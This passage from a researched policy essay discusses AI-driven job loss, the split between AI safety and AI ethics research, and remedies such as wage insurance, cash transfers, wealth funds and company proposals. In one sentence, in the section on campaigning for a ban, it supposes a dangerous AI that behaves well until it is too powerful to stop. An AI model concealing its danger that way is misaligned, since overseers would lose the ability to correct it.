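Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners as well as researchers. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to build public pressure for action on AI, and the paper treats extinction as a real danger. They had no obvious wish to see messages about extinction fail, but they did have a reason to find a message that works. The method shows only which messages people prefer to others, so one of the 18 would come first even if none of them would get anybody to sign a petition. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly written line about extinction could have lowered that theme's score, as a line about an AI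 therapist did for mental health.

Their focus groups make the result for jobs look less useful to workers. Participants cared a great deal about employment but rarely thought of it as a political matter, and they often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility. In the group's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, but respondents ranked AI itself low among important problems, below unemployment.

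Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to testing of new models, independent audits and liability rules, which could also protect people from catastrophes. They admit that the effort might produce only symbolic measures. Workers have another reason to be careful, because an accountant who signs a petition out of fear for her job gains little from a rule that requires companies to test their models for dangerous abilities. If campaigners used concern about jobs mainly to pass such rules, that would also be a form of distraction, though not the kind Nature described, because workers would supply the political pressure and get very little in return.

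### Two research fields that rarely meet

Most researchers who work on AI's dangers belong to one of two fields. AI safety grew out of concern about losing control of advanced systems, and much of it is now technical work on making AI reliable. AI ethics studies fairness, accountability and the effects of systems already in use. The argument over whether extinction risk distracts from present harms is partly a dispute between these fields, and two studies have measured how far apart they are.

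Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched over 102,000 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard papers that matched by accident. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both. These conferences were clearly still publishing ethics research. But the counts are weak evidence of how much attention extinction receives, because three of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics or security and many of the "safety" papers deal with technical faults rather than extinction.

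Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among researchers with more than one paper. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp. After five steps from co-author to co-author, a safety researcher could reach 16.9% of ethics researchers, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random.

They also warn that the connections depend on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the camps. But the figure is still 53% when the labels are shuffled at random, because a few prolific authors hold almost any research network together, so the 58% is less alarming than it sounds. Just over half of the authors in the network had used terms from both fields, so the separation is less complete than the 83% suggests.

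For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including work that laboratories had published on their own websites. They used a language model to score each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field's positions, and again on how much it combined the concerns of both.

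| Type of paper | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | 95.4% of the total | Doesn't seriously discuss the other field |
| Coexisting | 72 | Links the two sets of concerns without examining the disagreement |
| Bridging | 59 | Examines the disagreement and looks for common ground |
| Confrontational | 32 | Rejects the other field's view of the problem |

Only 1.5% of ethics papers were confrontational, and the share among safety papers was less than a quarter of that, so the public quarrel is a poor guide to what most researchers write.

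Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but their scores can't show whether an omission was deliberate. Someone who has found a better way to spot faulty data has no particular reason to write about extinction or racial bias. The scores are also rough. When the two researchers rated 272 papers themselves, their ratings agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings.

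Neither study tracked funding, so evidence that AI safety and AI ethics researchers ignore each other doesn't show that they take each other's resources. Job loss isn't a central topic in either field, and economists produce most of the research on employment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did find that AI's effects on labour conditions feature much more in ethics papers than in safety papers.

### What should AI safety cover?

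One way to end the dispute would be to merge the fields. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that a project should count as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is extinction, a racist loan decision or a lost livelihood. They think many researchers would agree in principle but act as if the field were only about future catastrophes.

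They argue in part that the technical problems overlap. A language model produces hate speech and bomb instructions because it learned from text that contained both. Most safety experiments also use current systems. If safety meant only preventing future catastrophes, two researchers could run nearly the same experiment, and only the one who mentioned superintelligence would count as working on safety.

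Harding and Kirk-Giannini also expect a broader field to reduce harm more effectively, because funders would judge each project on its merits. Some people fear that catastrophic risks would then lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that those risks would no longer get priority automatically, but that work on extinction would still come first if it prevented the most harm. They suspect that it wouldn't. They want AI companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams, and conferences to accept both kinds of work.

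Hazra and colleagues go further and say that AI safety should prioritise the future of work. They think the greatest immediate risk from AI may be the loss of people's agency and economic dignity. A worker who can no longer predict what she will earn in ten years can't easily plan a mortgage or a pension, even if she never loses her job. They criticise researchers who build tests of how well AI makes hospital decisions without asking what will happen to the staff who make them now.

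They answer people who want the field to cover only catastrophes by arguing that economic damage could accumulate into one. This makes the case for attending to workers depend on a disputed link to existential risk. They also ask readers only to recognise an "additional need", which is much easier to accept than the claim in their title.

The main objection to both proposals is that a field that covers everything loses its focus. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition makes a labour economist who studies wage insurance an AI safety researcher if AI caused the job losses. That economist and a researcher who studies deception in language models could hardly review each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this kind of worry and say separate communities can pursue independent lines of research that a forced merger would dilute.

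A broad field can still have specialists, as medicine does. Judging projects on their merits is harder, because nobody can say how much a piece of safety research lowers the risk of extinction. Calling both the research and a scheme for displaced workers "AI safety" wouldn't help a committee choose between them.

Safety researchers could probably help workers most by using existing skills and data. They know how to test what AI can do without human help, and AI companies have records of how people use their systems. Economists have already used Anthropic's records to study young workers' jobs. Unemployment experts are better placed to design unemployment benefits.

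### Cooperation and real conflicts

Sætra and Danaher think the two sides could cooperate without merging if they borrowed a method from corporate risk management, in which each risk is placed on a grid by how likely it is and how much damage it would do. In their illustration, runaway AI is unlikely but extremely harmful, while discrimination is almost certain but less damaging overall. Someone then decides whether to tolerate each risk, reduce it, pass it to somebody else or stop the activity behind it. They compare this to a chemical company that has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which its whole business may have to change, so its managers would be foolish to argue about which is the real problem.

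The grid doesn't settle how to divide a budget, and people who disagree about the probability of extinction will put extinction in different squares. But if they used the grid, they would at least have to say where they disagree. It also makes it easier to recognise a common way of dealing with job loss, which is to pass the risk to somebody else, as a firm does when it replaces its staff and leaves them to the unemployment office. Sætra and Danaher call this "a nice option for corporations" but not for society.

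Some critics would refuse to fill in a grid with people who campaign on existential risk. Bender has said that such campaigners are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres link the movement to an ideology rooted in eugenics. These critics see the choice of which risks to discuss as already political, so working on the grid together would concede too much. Sætra and Danaher still see a slim chance of a truce on a few shared demands, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI.

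Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that papers engaging with both fields largely agree that competition between developers undermines safety precautions. Competition pushes firms to replace staff before anyone has prepared for the consequences, so slower development could give both workers and safety researchers more time. Hazra and colleagues see some logic in slowing down but doubt that it would work, because development might move to another country.

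Other conflicts would remain even if everyone acted in good faith. Hazra and colleagues want AI developers to publish their models and training data because they think workers will benefit more if a few giant companies don't control the technology. Many safety researchers worry that anyone could then remove a model's safeguards and use it to design a weapon. Both concerns are reasonable, and a published model can't be withdrawn. Safeguards can also conflict with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing abusive language made models more biased against marginalised groups.

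The most awkward conflict between protecting jobs and AI safety research is over reliability. Firms still need people partly because AI makes mistakes that someone has to catch. Safety researchers are trying to make AI do what its users intend and make fewer dangerous errors, and each success makes it easier for firms to do without those people. A law requiring a person to approve an AI system's important decisions would suit both workers and safety researchers today, because it would preserve jobs and keep people in control. If the systems became safe enough to need no approval, only workers would still have a reason to support the law.

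## What would taking these harms seriously require?

The main AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for before releasing a model. The 2025 versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind focus on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research, and none of them covers job loss.

The criteria in OpenAI's framework help explain the omission. Among other things, a danger has to be measurable, severe, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Losing millions of jobs over several years would be severe, but it wouldn't be sudden and the economy could recover. A test before release also can't show how many employers will replace staff with the model. These are fair reasons for handling job loss separately. But the companies have promised safeguards before releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon, and their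 frameworks contain no similar promise about a model that could do the work of a million clerks.

European law leaves more room to treat job loss as a risk. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, which include harm to "society as a whole". A 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, and the code mentions economic security as one area to consider. A company could therefore include labour disruption in its assessment, but the code doesn't require every signatory to do so.

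NIST, the American standards agency, also left jobs out of its list of 12 risks from generative AI, which includes chemical weapons and privacy. Frazier (2024), in *AI Will Displace American Workers*, was shocked by the omission.

### Finding out who is losing work

In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025), it would require major companies and federal agencies to report layoffs and other job effects of AI to the Labor Department every quarter. The bill went to committee and has not become law. A second bipartisan bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would add questions about AI to federal surveys and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that its sponsors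 were still seeking support at a hearing in July.

The states have moved faster. In September 2026 California's governor signed a law requiring written notice to workers when AI is responsible for mass layoffs (ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026)). It takes effect on 1 January. By December three states had disclosure rules of this kind, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). New York's legislature also passed a bill that could make businesses with more than 50 employees report every year on how AI affects their hiring (The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026)). In late August its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it.

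These rules rely on employers to report honestly whether AI caused a layoff, which they may not know. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from an AI policy research centre, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. New York has asked employers about automation on its layoff notices since March 2025, and none reported any in the first few months. Yet employers readily mention AI in public. Giella cites a count by Challenger, Gray and Christmas in which companies blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 figure averages about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of the layoffs that official figures recorded in September.

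Records that don't rely on employers' explanations are more useful. Hyman and colleagues' monthly tracker of California unemployment claims showed no statewide surge up to May 2026, but claims from exposed occupations had risen sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area. In September, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations fell from about 52,200 to 49,900. A tracker like this could detect mass layoffs within weeks, though it would miss graduates who never got a job.

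The labour economist Liya Palagashvili told the Senate hearing that employers could help count these harms by adding each worker's occupation to the wage records they already file. Officials could then see junior accounting jobs disappear even if nobody was laid off. This would mean more paperwork for employers and wouldn't give workers any financial support, but it would help governments target the other remedies.

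### Helping people reach the next job

Unemployment insurance is the quickest way to get money to people who have lost their jobs. In most American states it lasts up to 26 weeks. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October would extend it to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The bill would also create an allowance for people the normal system doesn't cover, such as gig workers, and pay people displaced by technology for up to 26 more weeks while they retrain. Blake thought it was unlikely to get through a committee that Republicans controlled.

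The best evidence suggests that longer unemployment benefits do little to discourage people from looking for work when jobs are scarce, although this is the usual objection to them. After the 2008 crisis, Congress extended benefits to as long as 99 weeks in some states, and the economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis estimated that this raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. Running out of benefits does harm people. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel found that households cut their spending by about 12% when their benefits ran out. At $450 a week, another 26 weeks would cost $11,700 per person, or $11.7 billion for a million people.

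Coverage is a more serious problem. The core American system covers only three in ten jobless workers, according to a policy expert quoted by the Office of Senator Michael Bennet. The extra weeks might also never start, because unemployment stays far below the 8.5% trigger in the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues.

The United States has tried wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. The scheme paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. In the two years after losing their jobs, eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be working. The government recovered the cost because it paid less in unemployment benefits and collected more tax.

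A Canadian experiment in the 1990s with more generous payments had little effect on how quickly people returned to work, so the American result may not hold everywhere. The insurance also covers only a small part of the loss. Someone whose pay falls from $60,000 a year to $45,000 would receive $7,500 a year and reach the limit after 16 months. That limit is about an eighth of the long-term loss that Davis and von Wachter found for a man on the same starting salary who lost his job in a good economy.

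Retraining is popular with politicians, but evaluations of large government programmes have found mixed results. Programmes that train people for particular jobs with employers who are hiring have done much better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of four such schemes and found earnings gains of 14 to 39% in the year after training. One of them, WorkAdvance, cost roughly $5,000 to $7,000 per participant. But the schemes chose applicants who seemed likely to succeed. They also mostly helped low-paid people into better jobs, whereas an accountant who used to earn $90,000 would need to replace a high salary. The results also depend on employers having vacancies, so a scheme that works for 500 people in one city may not work for five million.

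*Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026), a collection of statements supporting a bill introduced in September, endorses taxing the AI industry to fund training and a stronger safety net. The tax would settle who pays, but the government would still have to find good courses, as well as jobs for people to train for.

### Income if the work doesn't return

Longer benefits, wage insurance and retraining are all designed for an economy in which most people who lose a job eventually find another. If demand for human work fell permanently, these policies would help less and less. Frazier gives the example of a video game designer who loses work on two-dimensional graphics and learns to make three-dimensional ones, but then a new model takes over that work too.

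Governments could give people cash. In a trial by the non-profit OpenResearch, which Altman helped to fund, 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and a control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Those who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group and were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job. They were less stressed at first, but this faded after the first year. Working less is a drawback when employers need staff, but it might be an advantage if there were too little work to go round, because it would leave more hours for others. Nobody has tested this. The trial took place in a normal labour market, where recipients could still look for jobs.

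The main objection to a universal payment is its cost. Paying $1,000 a month to all of the roughly 270 million American adults would take $3.2 trillion a year, about a tenth of the economy. Giving the same amount only to five million people who had run out of unemployment benefits or couldn't find a first job would cost $60 billion. But officials would have to decide who qualified, and might require people to keep applying for jobs that no longer existed.

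Some of the money could come from taxing capital more, which would also let governments tax wages less. In a 2020 study, Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the US taxes labour at 25.5 to 33.5%, but equipment and software at only 5 to 10%. Suppose a firm can pay a clerk $90,000 or buy software that does the same work for $100,000. If tax adds 30% to the cost of the clerk and 5% to the cost of the software, the clerk costs $117,000 and the software $105,000. The firm therefore replaces the clerk, even though the software costs more before tax. In the economists' model, the best combination of taxes would raise employment by about 4%.

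This is a good reason to reduce the difference between the two tax rates, even if AI displaces few people. It is a weaker reason for a special tax on AI, which would also slow down uses that help people, such as software that spots tumours. A small levy wouldn't raise much, either. If AI companies sold $300 billion of services a year, the 3% that Amodei has suggested would bring in $9 billion, or about $33 per adult. Wyden has also proposed taxing data centres, but companies can build those abroad. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports that Séb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that another proposal, Plan A, could fund a larger welfare state from data-centre permits alone.

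The public could also own part of the industry. A national fund could buy shares in AI companies and other businesses and pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska does with its oil money. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that Alaska's payments didn't reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time. But Alaska's dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. To pay every American adult $1,000 a year, a fund that distributed 4% of its value annually would need nearly $7 trillion. To pay $1,000 a month, it would need about $81 trillion, roughly two and a half times the country's annual output.

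A fund of that size would take decades to build unless the government took large stakes in companies or AI made the fund's investments grow very quickly, so there is reason to start before most people need the money. But if voters' incomes depended on the profits of AI companies, they might oppose safety rules that reduced those profits.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework for the United States that ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. The rate was then 4.3%, according to Fortune (2026).

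| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for firms that move staff to new roles |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for badly hit industries, monthly payments to people without benefits, government rules and incentives to manage the pace of displacement |
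| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, public spending on jobs in care and education; possibly new taxes, a basic income and public wealth funds |

Anthropic wants to begin the investment accounts early because they grow slowly. The government already funds accounts for some children at birth, and Anthropic would extend these to adults and let the accounts hold shares in AI companies. At a return of 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $2,400 after 18 years, so the accounts would need far more money than that to replace anyone's wages. Anthropic accepts that the accounts do nothing for people who lose their jobs soon.

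The framework distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in demand for labour. After a temporary shock, governments would withdraw support as the job market recovered. If the fall lasted, payments would move towards the same amount for everyone, because it is hard to justify paying a former lawyer more than a former cleaner after both have been out of work for years. Anthropic warns that some measures from the first two stages could do harm in the third by tying income more closely to employment. It doesn't yet endorse particular policies for that stage.

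Unemployment is a familiar and timely measure, but a poor trigger on its own, because it can stay low while pay falls sharply, as in one version of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Anthropic also wants governments to watch wages, workforce participation and labour's share of income, but gives no thresholds for them. The gap between the second and third stages of its framework is also wide. The framework doesn't specify which peak in American unemployment it means, the 14.8% reached in 2020 or the roughly 25% reached in the 1930s.

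OpenAI had published a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, two months earlier. OpenAI's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, includes a public wealth fund, higher taxes on capital and AI-driven gains, and benefits that employees keep when they change jobs. Cash, training and wage insurance would expand automatically once disruption passed a set threshold, but the summary gives no figure for it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026), the paper also suggests trials of a 32-hour week, and AI companies would provide some of the money for the fund. OpenAI calls the ideas exploratory. In August it announced grants to 14 independent projects, some of which are meant to test such ideas.

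The paper also suggests temporary help for workers in particular industries. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects that Trade Adjustment Assistance, a similar programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, had strict eligibility rules that kept people from getting benefits. An AI version would face the problem that employers often can't or won't attribute a layoff to AI. Basing help on job loss, whatever its cause, would avoid that problem but cost more.

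Both companies have an interest in how governments respond. The Next Web describes OpenAI's paper as partly a strategy to shape regulation "before regulation shapes it", and notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics quoted by Fortune called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Most of the proposals would let the companies keep selling AI as fast as they can while taxpayers dealt with much of the damage. If public funds bought shares in AI companies, they could also push up the share price.

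That isn't a reason to reject a good policy, and some of the proposals would cost the companies money. Anthropic lists taxes on AI use and accepts that governments may have to slow displacement. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* commits $200 million to research on economic policies and $150 million to a fellowship programme, and accepts that voluntary action is no substitute for government. The research money could be valuable because so few of these policies have good evidence behind them. It would be tiny as relief, since $200 million would pay for another 26 weeks of benefits for only about 17,000 people.

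### Which remedies also reduce existential risk

Most of these policies would do little about existential risk. Wage insurance doesn't make an AI system safer or stop a dictator from controlling one. At most, it could help a society cope with another disaster. Frazier sees some practical overlap, because the experts who monitor AI's effects on jobs could help detect other dangers, and a system for quick emergency payments would be useful after an attack with an AI-designed bioweapon. He points out that safety measures do less to reduce economic harms, since a switch that turns off a dangerous AI does nothing for a profession that is losing its work.

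Keeping people in key posts, such as those of soldiers and senior officials, has a more direct effect but protects few jobs. Whittlestone thinks such limits on automation may win support more easily if people believe that control of the world is at stake. She also suggests looking for ways to give people power that doesn't depend on having a job, and tracking AI's share of the economy as a warning sign.

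Spreading ownership could help, depending on what people own. If a thousand people held all the shares in the main AI companies, paying everyone else a dividend would make the public richer but leave those thousand in charge. Voting shares would give the public some control, although a government that voted on everyone's behalf could abuse that power.

Slower deployment would give workers time to retrain and institutions time to notice that they are handing over too much to AI. Anthropic would support rules to slow displacement at around 10% unemployment, but only if they applied to every firm, because a company that slows down alone loses business to its rivals. Slower deployment also delays benefits such as better medicine. It may not make a sudden takeover less likely, because a laboratory could still train a more dangerous model under a law that stops banks from replacing their clerks.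 Sterri and Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that slower deployment could even increase that risk. Investors might keep funding research while they waited for the restrictions to end, and companies would then release much more powerful systems all at once.

### Using anger over automation to win a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred want to stop research on advanced AI. They think humanity may need a long-lasting international ban, though they would also count a temporary moratorium as a ban, and they ask what could create enough political pressure for one. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have suggested that it might be better to let some small accidents happen and use them to win support, because preventing every one could leave the public complacent. Sterri and Skjelbred object that allowing serious accidents is hard to justify. They add that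 an accident that would win support may never happen, because a dangerous AI could behave well until it was too powerful to stop.

They propose to rally people around job losses instead of accidents. Companies can dismiss an accident as a fault they have fixed, but they can't dismiss millions of unemployed people that way. Trade unions have members in many countries, and small businesses that feared ruin might join them. Together they could demand that governments freeze AI at a level where it no longer threatens people's work, which would also protect everyone from more dangerous systems.

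This requires automation to come quickly. If it came slowly, some people would find new jobs, governments could calm others with small concessions, and many would blame themselves for not keeping their skills up to date. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that campaigners might have to support faster automation for a while and oppose policies that reduce the harm to workers, including labour protections and a basic income, arguing that "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion."

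They admit that this is ethically dubious and might increase the danger. Unemployed experts could misuse AI, an authoritarian movement could exploit the anger, and unstable countries might be more likely to go to war. But they argue that it would be hard to build a coalition before workers felt threatened. They also consider automation a more acceptable harm than an accident, because firms are normally allowed to replace workers with machines with proper notice, and almost everyone benefits in the long run.

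That defence doesn't fit the plan very well. If campaigners then won a ban on advanced AI, displaced workers might never receive the long-run benefits that were supposed to justify their losses. Replacing a worker to produce something more cheaply is also different from wanting her to suffer so that she will join a campaign. Opposing a basic income would deprive her of help her government might otherwise have given her.

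The plan might also defeat itself. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise that workers would hardly trust campaigners who had done nothing to prevent automation. Some campaigners would have to speed up automation while others organised the people it hurt, and the strategy could collapse if this became public. Even if it stayed secret, unions might settle for higher benefits or guaranteed jobs, which would be reasonable for their members but wouldn't stop the research.

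Another objection is that AI could become dangerous before it displaces enough people to cause an uprising. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that developers need to sell useful products to keep their investors, so widespread automation will probably come first. That is plausible, but investors have funded years of research in the hope of later profits.

Campaigners could organise workers without making their lives worse. They could support generous help for people who lose their jobs, argue openly for limits on advanced AI, and let workers decide whether they want both. This might produce less anger and so less pressure for a ban. But they wouldn't have to hide their plans from the people whose support they wanted, and displaced workers would get some help even if the ban never came.
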